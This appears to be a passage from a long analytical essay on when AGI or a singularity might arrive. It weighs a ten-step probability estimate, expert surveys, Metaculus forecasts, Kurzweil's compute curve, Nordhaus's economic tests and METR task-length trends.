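Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They admit that a framework with ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a low number, and that it could be unfair if it left out parallel routes or if its estimates weren't conditional on the earlier steps. They deny that theirs has either flaw. They also say that the contest's short deadline makes many of the steps less likely, and they expect transformative AGI to be substantially more likely after 2043.

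Their critics had more success when they objected that the steps depend on one another. Sanders replied that the estimates already allowed for this, and that without assuming the earlier steps he would have put the probability of the growth in chip production far below 46%. But some of the later estimates seem to be based on the world of 2023. Much of the risk from war, for example, came from the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan. If chip production had already grown massively, as the fifth step requires, much of it would probably be elsewhere. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the war estimate might be too pessimistic. A severe depression also seems less likely than usual in a world where AI is about to do nearly all work cheaply.

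A deeper objection is that for some of the steps, we should add their effects instead of multiplying their probabilities. Imagine five independent influences on the date of AGI, each equally likely to turn out better or worse than expected. The chance that all five turn out better is 3%, but the chance that their combined effect is better than expected is 50%, because good luck with one can make up for bad luck with another. For example, better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and a clever enough machine might manage with clumsy robots. On this view, a setback usually delays AGI without preventing it, so a forecast should estimate whether the total delay exceeds the time available.

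Sanders answered that the calculation averaged over a wide range of possible computing needs, so it already accounted for efficient algorithms. He conceded less on robots. If existing robot bodies were good enough for most jobs, he argued, companies could already hire people around the world to operate them remotely for a dollar an hour, and hardly any company does. This is a good argument about robots in 2023, but it doesn't justify treating the steps as independent when progress on one makes another easier.

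The list is also lopsided, because half its items are events that could slow AI down and none are events that could speed it up. One critic added three: an international race, an expensive AGI that makes key scientific discoveries, and a boom that floods AI with investment. If each has a 5% chance of putting the world back on track for 2043, the total rises from 0.4% to more than 14%. At 1% each, it rises to more than 3%. These percentages are only illustrations, and a boom might not be enough if the world is decades behind schedule. Sanders replied that the paper had given no explicit probability to such events and that it was very reasonable to include them. This is a large concession, because an estimate is unreliable if adding three unlikely events can raise it more than thirtyfold.

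People who expect an early singularity can misuse the method just as easily. They could say that AGI will fail to arrive by 2043 only if four things all happen: algorithms stall, extra spending doesn't overcome the problem, AI doesn't help with the research, and no other country succeeds. At 50% each, the chance of no AGI by 2043 would be about 6%. Anyone who rejects this calculation has the same reason to doubt the 0.4% estimate.

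### What has happened to the ten factors

About three years of the twenty have passed, and the evidence since 2023 favours some of the steps much more than others.

The estimate for algorithms should go up, because GPT-6 Astra works out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical successful human, and AI systems now do part of the research at the companies that build them. The rejected conference papers are a reason to keep the estimate below 100%.

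The estimate for fast learning should also rise, but mainly for work on a computer. Sanders's favourite example of slow learning was the self-driving car, which he said was learning more slowly than a teenager. By 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week, which shows that machines can learn to drive among real people. But Waymo and its predecessor at Google had taken about sixteen years to reach that point, which supports his claim about speed.

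Costs have fallen quickly. Tadepalli's estimate was that the compute needed for a given score on a science test falls about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate a 100,000-fold improvement takes

ln 100,000 / ln 2.5 ≈ 12.6 years,

which would be complete around 2036. The trend may not last, and it may not apply to every kind of work. New abilities also tend to start out expensive, as Astra's skill at games did. Still, 16% now looks too low. The estimate for chips and power should rise as well, because spending on data centres has grown enormously, although electricity is a tighter limit than money.

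Robots remain mostly untested. No robot can yet do most physical jobs for what a human would be paid, and progress in language models is poor evidence that robot hands and batteries will improve.

The evidence on regulation is mixed. The United States has refused to slow AI down and the European Union has postponed some of its rules, but employees of AI companies have asked governments for the power to slow development. The estimate for delays caused by AI itself should fall a little because the Hugging Face break-in led to pauses, though they lasted only weeks.

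The estimates for war, pandemics and depressions have hardly been tested. No such disaster has derailed AI since 2023, but that was likely under the estimates over so short a time. If the 30% risk that war derails AI was spread evenly over twenty years, getting through the first three raises the chance of avoiding it altogether only from 70% to 74%.

For example, if the probability for algorithms rises to 85%, learning to 60%, cost to 50% and chips to 70%, while the other six stay the same, the total becomes 4%. That is ten times the original figure but still small. Someone could accept a lot of good news about AI and still get a low number, largely because so many probabilities are multiplied together.

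A different milestone changes the result more. An intelligence explosion doesn't require cheap robots, swimming teachers or a wage of $25 an hour. If only algorithms, chips and the five possible derailments are kept, the paper's original estimates give about 10%. That figure is rough, because the chip estimate is for enough chips to replace most of the world's workforce, which an explosion wouldn't need. A list for an explosion would also have to include a condition missing from the paper's list, that returns to research stay high enough for each speed-up to lead to another.

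Sanders thought his biggest disagreement with his critics was about how fast AI would improve itself. In 2023 he imagined AI doing half of the work at OpenAI, which he thought had about 400 employees. They could then do the work of 800, which he considered great but not path-breaking, because tasks that are hard to automate and a shortage of chips for experiments would still hold them back. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed looks a lot like his scenario, so it doesn't refute him. A second doubling caused by the first would be much harder for him to explain.

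### How claimed prerequisites have fared

Long before language models, people were confident about what machines would need to become intelligent. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made one of the clearest such claims in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but argued that nobody could write the software for it without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and that Kurzweil's date of 2045 would require a huge acceleration in brain research.

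Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow down. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to get any further, an effect Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. They wrote that progress in neuroscience, nuclear fusion and cancer research comes in unpredictable flashes of insight between long stretches of slow laboratory work, rather than following a smooth exponential curve like the one for computer chips.

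Kurzweil replied the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain can't be as complicated as they feared, because its design has to fit into the human genome. He put the genome at about 50 million bytes after compression, with about half of it devoted to the brain. Specifying every circuit separately would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times, and engineers need to understand only those patterns.

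Kurzweil's reply doesn't show that understanding the brain would be quick. He was right that the genome can't list every connection, but a short set of instructions can still produce something very hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet people have studied the game for centuries. A genome also works only inside a living cell, and the brain it builds keeps learning for decades.

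Language models made much of this argument irrelevant. Their developers took a loose idea from neuroscience, the artificial neuron of the 1940s, and relied on training for the rest. They don't fully understand how the brain or their own models produce language. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, where mapping a human brain is still far out of reach, but it doesn't apply in the same way to the route AI research took. AI has its own version of the brake, because good ideas get harder to find.

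Strictly speaking, Allen and Greaves could still be right, because their claim was about software that could start a singularity, and no software has started one. They might say that present systems lack lasting memory and good research judgement because nobody knows how brains produce them. But it is no longer convincing that we must understand cognition before we can build machines that converse, program and prove theorems, though all three once seemed to require it.

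In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions.

Computing power, on the other hand, did delay progress. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. In 2012 a University of Toronto team used the same basic approach, with some improvements, to recognise objects in photographs. Their network misclassified about 15% of the test pictures, compared with 26% for the next best entry in the competition, and this result convinced much of the field that neural networks worked. The Bell Labs researchers had the central idea 23 years earlier, but they lacked the fast graphics chips and the million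 or so labelled photographs that the Toronto team used.

In the neural network case, people already had a method that improved with more computing power, and could see that they didn't have enough. People had no working method in the brain and chess cases, so they inferred a requirement from how humans do the task. Such requirements deserve less confidence, because a machine may do the task differently. Three cases are far too few to show how often claimed prerequisites turn out to be real, and famous mistakes are easier to remember than correct warnings.

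By this standard, a shortage of compute for experiments is a more credible obstacle to an intelligence explosion than a missing theory of the mind. Research judgement falls in between, because the reviewers could describe the failure in the two rejected papers, but nobody knows whether more of the same training would correct it.

### Evidence or a view of history

People who look at the same record often draw opposite lessons from it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that this is the real source of the dispute about whether AGI will transform society. They are political scientists at Georgetown University, and they divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect a profound change, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. They trace the disagreement to three questions:

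- whether intelligence is possible outside biology;
- how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology;
- what path technological progress follows over the long run.

Technical knowledge of present systems doesn't settle any of these. Kurzweil, for instance, accepts that every technology eventually levels off, but he expects a new one to take over each time, so that the sequence as a whole keeps accelerating. A sceptic can agree that each technology levels off and see no reason why another must replace it.

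Much of this depends on how quickly innovations remove bottlenecks. Suppose four bottlenecks must be removed one after another. If each takes two years, the total delay is eight years. If each takes 23 years, as long as it took for neural networks to get enough computing power and data, the total is 92 years. The example people reason from can affect their estimate more than anything in a list of probabilities. Those who think of computer chips will expect something like the shorter delay, and those who think of nuclear fusion will expect something like the longer one.

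Confidence in an accelerating curve has misled people before. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams took the doubling of coal production as his model for all technological progress in 1904. He later extended his law of acceleration to human thought and predicted, wrongly, that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal was a poor guide because growth in one resource doesn't have to be matched by growth in everything else. The same problem arises when people extend a curve for computer chips to the whole of civilisation.

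But the dispute isn't only about history, because new results have changed some people's minds. Chollet changed his after Astra's scores on his own test, and Narayanan has changed his position on recursive self-improvement. If their views rested entirely on a philosophy of history, a few months of results should not have moved them.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement more systematically, though they studied the risks of AI rather than its timing. They used several language models to break down arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast and sort each premise into one of five types: a current fact, a forecast, a definition, a belief about causes, or a value judgement. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same subject to find where the two conflicted.

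On the risk of human extinction, 82% of the 9,182 pairs reached incompatible conclusions. For jobs, the figure was 37%. In both debates, the disagreements came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes, and rarely from different views of current facts. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the present state of AI, and both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will gain new abilities and whether people could recover from a failure.

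The method has obvious weaknesses. The guests on one podcast aren't a fair sample of experts, and about three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. Two people checked the results for thirty of the speakers. Definitions probably matter more in the argument about dates than they did here, because people mean so many different things by AGI and the singularity.

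Even so, the finding fits the argument over the 0.4% well. Sanders and his critics mostly agreed about what AI could do in 2023. They disagreed about whether a shortage of one thing stops progress or only slows it, and about how much AI would speed up its own development. Such causal beliefs often come from a person's reading of history, but evidence can also test them, and on this point Koçak and colleagues are more hopeful than Fisher and Severini. Koçak and colleagues expect evidence to help observers more than participants. There is some reason to expect this, since opposing experts in an earlier project hardly moved towards each other over months of structured discussion of AI risk.

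## What surveys of experts say

Surveys can show how widely experts disagree and which way opinion is moving, though they can't settle the disagreement. The longest series of surveys about AI comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers responded in December 2024, so their answers don't take into account the systems and incidents of the following two years.

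### How a survey arrives at a year

AI Impacts sends its survey to people who have recently published in leading venues for AI research. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the latest round went to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 sets of answers after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether people with strong views about the future of AI were more likely to answer.

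The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts asks respondents when this will be feasible, whether or not anyone has adopted it, and tells them to assume that science continues without major disruption. Their dates should therefore not include delays from a hospital being slow to buy new software or from a world war.

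AI Impacts asks the question in two forms, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes for a similar survey in 2019. In the fixed-years form, people estimate how likely HLMI is to exist in 10 years, in 50 years and at a point in between. In the fixed-probabilities form, they estimate how many years it will take for the chance to reach levels such as 10% and 50%. People tend to give later dates in the fixed-years form, although the two forms should produce the same dates.

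*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, fits a smooth curve to each person's answers to show how the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rises over time. It then averages the curves into what it calls the aggregate forecast. Headlines report the year in which this forecast reaches 50%.

The year in which the average curve passes 50% can obscure how divided respondents are. Suppose 51% are certain that HLMI will arrive in 2035 and the other 49% are certain that it will arrive in 2085. The average curve passes 50% in 2035. If two in every hundred respondents switch from the first group to the second, it doesn't pass 50% until 2085, half a century later. No one in either group expects HLMI to arrive in the years between.

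Real answers are more evenly spread, but they still cover a very wide range. The 2023 survey put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. Answers about risk vary just as widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median researcher in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

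This spread reflects both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) studied a different group of experts and found that each source accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts. Even if those experts had agreed perfectly, their forecasts would still have covered a wide range of dates.

### Every task, or every occupation

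AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the year in which the aggregate forecast reaches a 50% probability for each milestone.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
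| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In eight years, experts' forecasts of the time until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to 18. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT.

In the right-hand column, the latest answers put full automation 56 years after HLMI, which is strange. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reported the same problem in the first survey and described the two questions as logically equivalent.

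No respondent necessarily contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains. But it assigned them at random, so the groups should have given similar dates if the wording made no difference. There are at least three likely reasons why they didn't:

- Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimate when machines could take over several particular jobs, and they name one they expect to be among the last. They then have a surgeon or a judge in mind, while "every task" is abstract.
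- Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science will continue without major disruption.
- A job may seem to be more than its tasks, because someone has to decide what needs doing and take responsibility for it.

Nobody knows how much each of these contributes. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski tried to avoid the problem by pooling both groups from 2023. He also used more flexible curves, and medians, which give less weight to extreme answers than averages do. His date was 2073, 26 years later than the 2047 that most newspapers reported. The pooled figure uses more of the evidence, but it is a compromise between two sets of answers that can't both be right.

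The same survey therefore contains both an early date and a late one. Quoting only 2042 or only 2098 leaves out a disagreement larger than the whole change since 2016.

### After HLMI

A few of AI Impacts' survey questions concern something much closer to a singularity. One presents an argument that when AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent thought the argument had an "about even" chance of being broadly correct. 54% rated its chances "about even" or better, compared with 51% in 2016.

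Assuming HLMI exists, the median respondent in 2022 gave an 80% chance that technology would improve dramatically faster within thirty years of HLMI, for example by a factor of ten, and a 60% chance that machines would by then be vastly better than people at all professions. Researchers were much more doubtful about short periods. In the 2016 survey, the median chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI was 20%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 50%.

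Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a similar pattern from a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent expected HLMI around 2040 to 2050, and respondents expected superintelligence less than thirty years after that. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI more loosely, as machines that can match a typical human at most professions.

These answers give a rough date for a singularity in the wide sense. If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, and technology then has an 80% chance of speeding up about tenfold within thirty years, the chance of both happening by 2072 is at least 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. It is somewhat higher if we include cases where HLMI arrives after 2042 but the speed-up follows quickly. The two inputs come from different surveys, and an average researcher has no special knowledge of how economies grow. Still, most of the researchers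 who doubt a sudden explosion don't seem to expect centuries of ordinary progress.

### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly, which makes it easier to see whether people have changed their minds. The panel's experts include AI scientists, economists and policy researchers. The panel also has members of the public and about sixty superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions about world politics in earlier tournaments.

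In its April and May 2026 round, the institute defined AGI as an AI system on sale to customers that could outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do this on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as a person. This definition is easier to meet than HLMI because it doesn't require robots, but it is far beyond what a typical worker can do.

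According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with an expected year of 2047.

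People often quote 2050 as the panel's date for AGI, but it applies only to futures in which AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% gives these rough overall chances:

- 20% by 2039;
- 40% by 2050;
- 60% by 2065.

The overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057. Even so, superforecasters' estimates have risen considerably. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, they gave about a 20% chance that by 2050 Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed. The same multiplication now gives about 40% by 2047, although the two definitions differ.

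Both questions are about what people will say, which isn't always what is true. The panel might announce AGI too soon, or keep denying that it exists long after it has arrived. The institute's wording has caused trouble before, when a reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objected to how it had reported forecasts about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The institute agreed to make clear that the forecasts were about which scenario would fit reality best, since none might fit exactly. The reader also suspected that the numbers weren't probabilities, because panellists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario. A panellist who expects 30% of colleagues to choose rapid progress may still be almost certain that it won't happen.

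The 2026 round also used Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of human beings at 10. Level 10 is probably the closest thing in the survey to a singularity. Even these cautious groups gave AI some chance of reaching it by 2040, 11% on average among the experts and 8.5% among the superforecasters. They considered level 8 the most likely outcome, at about 35%.

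The panel has tended to expect too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent test results that the institute's median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Another example came during the 2026 survey, when panellists predicted the longest software task, as METR measures it, that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when they began, and the median expert's forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours, so most of the progress that the experts expected by December had already happened.

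The same experts thought an eight-hour task wouldn't have even odds until 2030. The superforecasters said 2028.

### Forecasters with earlier dates

The predicted dates are much earlier on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and revise them at any time. In July 2026, the median forecast for the first "weakly general" AI was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The median for the first "general" AI was October 2032, based on about 1,900.

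The weak version must, among other things, pass a kind of Turing test and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The strong version must control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car and withstand two hours of questioning by people trying to expose it as a machine. A machine could pass these tests and still be unable to do many people's jobs, so 2032 and the institute's 2050 are forecasts of different events.

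Metaculus users' average estimate of the time until AGI fell from fifty years to five in four years, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. All five groups of forecasters in the review had shortened their estimates, and the review found none of them especially reliable.

The newest poll is by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 AI researchers online from October 1 to 9, 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 22% thought AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. The poll defined AGI loosely, as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the researchers, 26% thought AI systems could already improve themselves recursively with little human help, and 21%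 expected this within two years.

With only 103 people, each percentage could easily be off by eight or ten points even if the sample were random, and Playtech doesn't say how Cybernews chose them. How people are chosen can matter more than how many there are. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) surveyed specialists in AI and robotics who don't work specifically on AGI, because AGI researchers seemed likely to favour early dates. Its two expert groups gave medians of 2061 and 2065, compared with 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey. A group of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026 gave a median of 2033 for AGI. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it or worry about it, so the agreement within such groups is partly a result of who joins them.

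### The record so far

Some forecasts can already be checked, though not one for 2042. The researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was doing so by the end of 2022. They expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for undergraduates, by about 2050. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90.

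Progress has been slower in physical work than in computer work. The same researchers expected AI to drive trucks by 2027. Driverless trucks now carry freight on a few American routes but are far from replacing truck drivers in general. If this difference lasts, survey dates may be too late for an intelligence explosion, which needs mostly computer work, and about right or too early for HLMI, which requires AI to do every kind of work.

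Older forecasts, by contrast, were too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern, and experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts.

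The 18-year wait in the latest AI Impacts survey should worry anyone who relies on it, because 15 to 25 years is a convenient distance for a prediction. It is close enough to be exciting and far enough away that nobody will be embarrassed soon. But the wait in this series of surveys has fallen from 45 years, whereas it would have stayed at about 20 if experts always gave that answer.

The repeated shift toward earlier dates suggests that past surveys were too cautious, because forecasters who weigh evidence well should move their dates earlier about as often as later. But there have been only a few such revisions, and ChatGPT may account for most of the change. If researchers overreacted to one impressive product, the latest date may be too early, and the next revision could go the other way.

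The answers also vary a lot with things that should be irrelevant, which is another reason to doubt them. In 2016, researchers from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years and researchers from North America expected it in 74, although both groups published at the same conferences.

Close agreement would not guarantee accuracy either. Kauk asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question about extinction, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, including the results of earlier polls. Researchers also read those polls, so they could agree for the same reason.

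### Predictions within a lifetime

Some sceptics distrust predictions of a near date because of who makes them. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would one day copy their minds into computers. According to Rodney Brooks, she compared each predicted year with the year the predictor would turn seventy, and they matched. The writer Kevin Kelly later proposed the Maes–Garreau law, named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the lifetime of the person making them. If that were true of AI, the dates would be better evidence of people's hopes of being saved from death than of what machines will do.

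Kelly's evidence was anecdotal, and the law failed when Armstrong and Sotala tested it. They estimated each predictor's life expectancy and compared it with the predicted date for AI. Many of the dates fell long before the predictor's expected death, and many fell long after it. Armstrong and Sotala were testing a stricter version of the law, in which the predicted date falls right at the end of the predictor's life. Kelly's wording sets only a latest date, so only the dates after the predictor's expected death count against it.

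Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, used the same suspicion to argue for a very distant date in *In the Year 9595* (Scientific American, 2012). He is wary whenever a prophet says the biggest event in history will happen in the prophet's own lifetime. He says we should assume our own time isn't special, and that he would like to hear someone, for once, predict the year 2525 or 7510. He thinks AI that matches human intelligence is "centuries away".

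The suspicion is a sensible starting point. If every generation said "not in our lifetime", at most one would be wrong. But the rule gives the same answer whether machines are standing still or improving every month, so it can't be used to identify the exception. It also doesn't support Shermer's conclusion, because discarding every forecast that might be wishful thinking provides no evidence for the year 2525.

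Shermer's estimate of "centuries" must rest on his other argument, that scientists don't understand how even a roundworm thinks, let alone how a human brain produces consciousness. Allen and Greaves made much the same argument, and language models have since weakened it. Shermer jokes at the end that the singularity is ten years away and always will be, but in AI Impacts' surveys, at least, the expected wait has kept getting shorter.

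### Late dates and missing conditions

Survey answers such as 2098, or no AGI this century, are evidence for a late date, but they don't support the claim that social and technological conditions must come first. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task or occupation, not whether humanity must unite first or whether anyone needs nanotechnology to get there. A respondent who gives a late date may be thinking of clumsy robots or poor research judgement. For the HLMI question, AI Impacts also tells respondents to assume that science continues undisturbed, which removes most of the political obstacles.

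Of these surveys, the Cybernews poll, which asked researchers whether something fundamental is still missing, comes closest to testing the argument. About 52% said that AGI requires a basic breakthrough, and almost 70% said the same of superintelligence, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Yet about 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Because 52% and 66% add up to 118%, at least 18% of the researchers must hold both views about AGI, which implies that they expect the missing breakthrough by about 2031.

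## What trend extrapolation says

People who extrapolate trends explain how they arrived at a date, which survey respondents rarely do. They pick a quantity that has grown steadily, decide how high it must get before the event happens, and extend the trend line to that level. The date will be wrong if growth changes pace or if they picked the wrong level. A wrong level is harder to spot, because the line looks the same whichever level they pick.

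### Kurzweil's curve

Ray Kurzweil calls his version the law of accelerating returns. He argues that each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so information technology improves exponentially and the rate of improvement itself rises. His main graph shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, from the mechanical calculators of about 1900 through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to modern chips. The line curves upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would be straight.

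In *The Singularity Is Near*, he got from this graph to 2045 roughly as follows:

1. A human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion people do 10²⁶.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines will do 10³⁵.
4. That is a billion times as much as all human brains together.

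The predicted date depends on the factor of a billion and on Kurzweil's estimate of how much computing the brain does. If a factor of a million were enough, the singularity would come ten doublings earlier, which is ten years if computing per dollar doubles every year. It would come ten doublings later if the brain does a thousand times more computing than Kurzweil thinks.

Other people have extended much the same curve to very different dates. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. All three had considered the computing needed to run a brain. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra instead estimated the computing needed to train one, allowed for better algorithms,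 and arrived at a median of 2050.

Hardware has improved somewhat more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2020. A graphics card at that price in 2025 did roughly 5 × 10¹³ at ordinary precision and about 2 × 10¹⁵ at the low precision that AI can use, so it fell short by a factor of between five and two hundred. At the growth rate he projected, that shortfall amounts to a delay of years rather than decades.

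Kurzweil's other dated predictions have a mixed record. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to grade the predictions for 2019, and they judged more than half of them false. Kurzweil has generally been better at predicting what computers can do than what people will do with them. He expected a machine to beat the world chess champion by about 2000, and one did in 1997. He also expected people to dictate most of their text by 2009, but they did not.

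His economic predictions look weaker still. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes his 2005 claim that growth would make America's debts look like a molehill by 2040. More than half that time has passed, and the federal debt has roughly doubled relative to the economy.

The usual objection to such curves is that growth eventually flattens. Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, on which the growth rate at any moment is

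r(1 − x/K),

where x is the present level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth still runs at 99% of its original rate, and at 10% it runs at 90%. The data therefore give little warning until the ceiling is fairly close. The clock speed of processors rose enormously during the 1990s and then almost stopped around 2004, at three to four billion cycles per second.

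Kurzweil's answer, that a new technology takes over each time, worked in that case. Manufacturers put more processors on each chip, and graphics chips turned out to suit neural networks very well. Growth will certainly flatten eventually, as the objection holds, but without an estimate of K we can't tell whether that will happen before or after a singularity.

### Looking for a singularity in economic statistics

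William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for early signs of a runaway in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He modelled an economy in which information produces the capital that produces more information, faster every year, until output becomes infinite. *Eureka all day long* treats that infinity as proof that the model must fail eventually. But Nordhaus's tests are useful even so, because an economy heading that way should show symptoms long before it got there. These are his main tests:

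| Expected if a singularity is approaching | What he found |
|---|---|
| People spend a growing share of their money on the goods that get cheaper fastest | No |
| Productivity growth accelerates | No |
| Wages grow faster and faster | No |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | Yes, but slowly |
| Information technology makes up a growing share of capital | Yes, but slowly |

The two positive trends were so slow that extending them put a singularity about a century away or more.

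John Quiggin, an Australian economist who restated his view in October 2026, argues that cheaper computing need not raise growth much. A little growth accounting shows why this could be true. Suppose computing makes up 4% of the economy and its productivity grows by 30% a year, while productivity in everything else grows by 1%. Overall growth is then

0.04 × 30% + 0.96 × 1% ≈ 2.2%.

If computing becomes so cheap that people spend only 1% of their money on it, growth falls to 1.3%, even though computers keep improving just as fast. Nordhaus's spending test matters because rapid progress in one sector lifts the whole economy only if that sector's share of spending doesn't shrink as its prices fall.

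The argument is strong against predictions of a singularity based only on the trend in computing prices. It is weaker if machines replace workers, because wages make up more than half of national income in most rich countries. If machines could do work worth 60% of the economy and improved by 30% a year, the same formula would give annual growth of about 18%. The 60% share would probably shrink too, as spending moved to whatever machines still couldn't do.

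An intelligence explosion would also show up late in economic statistics. Nordhaus's figures end before ChatGPT, and AI could improve itself a great deal inside a few laboratories before the effects appeared in national productivity. His tests are better evidence about a singularity in the wide sense, which requires the whole economy to change.

### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

Forecasters now argue about trends in what AI systems can do. The best known is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model's chance of success is 50%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter because it requires the model to be more reliable.

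| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The models themselves often finish such tasks in much less time.

The doubling time depends on the years measured. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put it at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a revised set of tasks, gave 89 days for the period since 2024.

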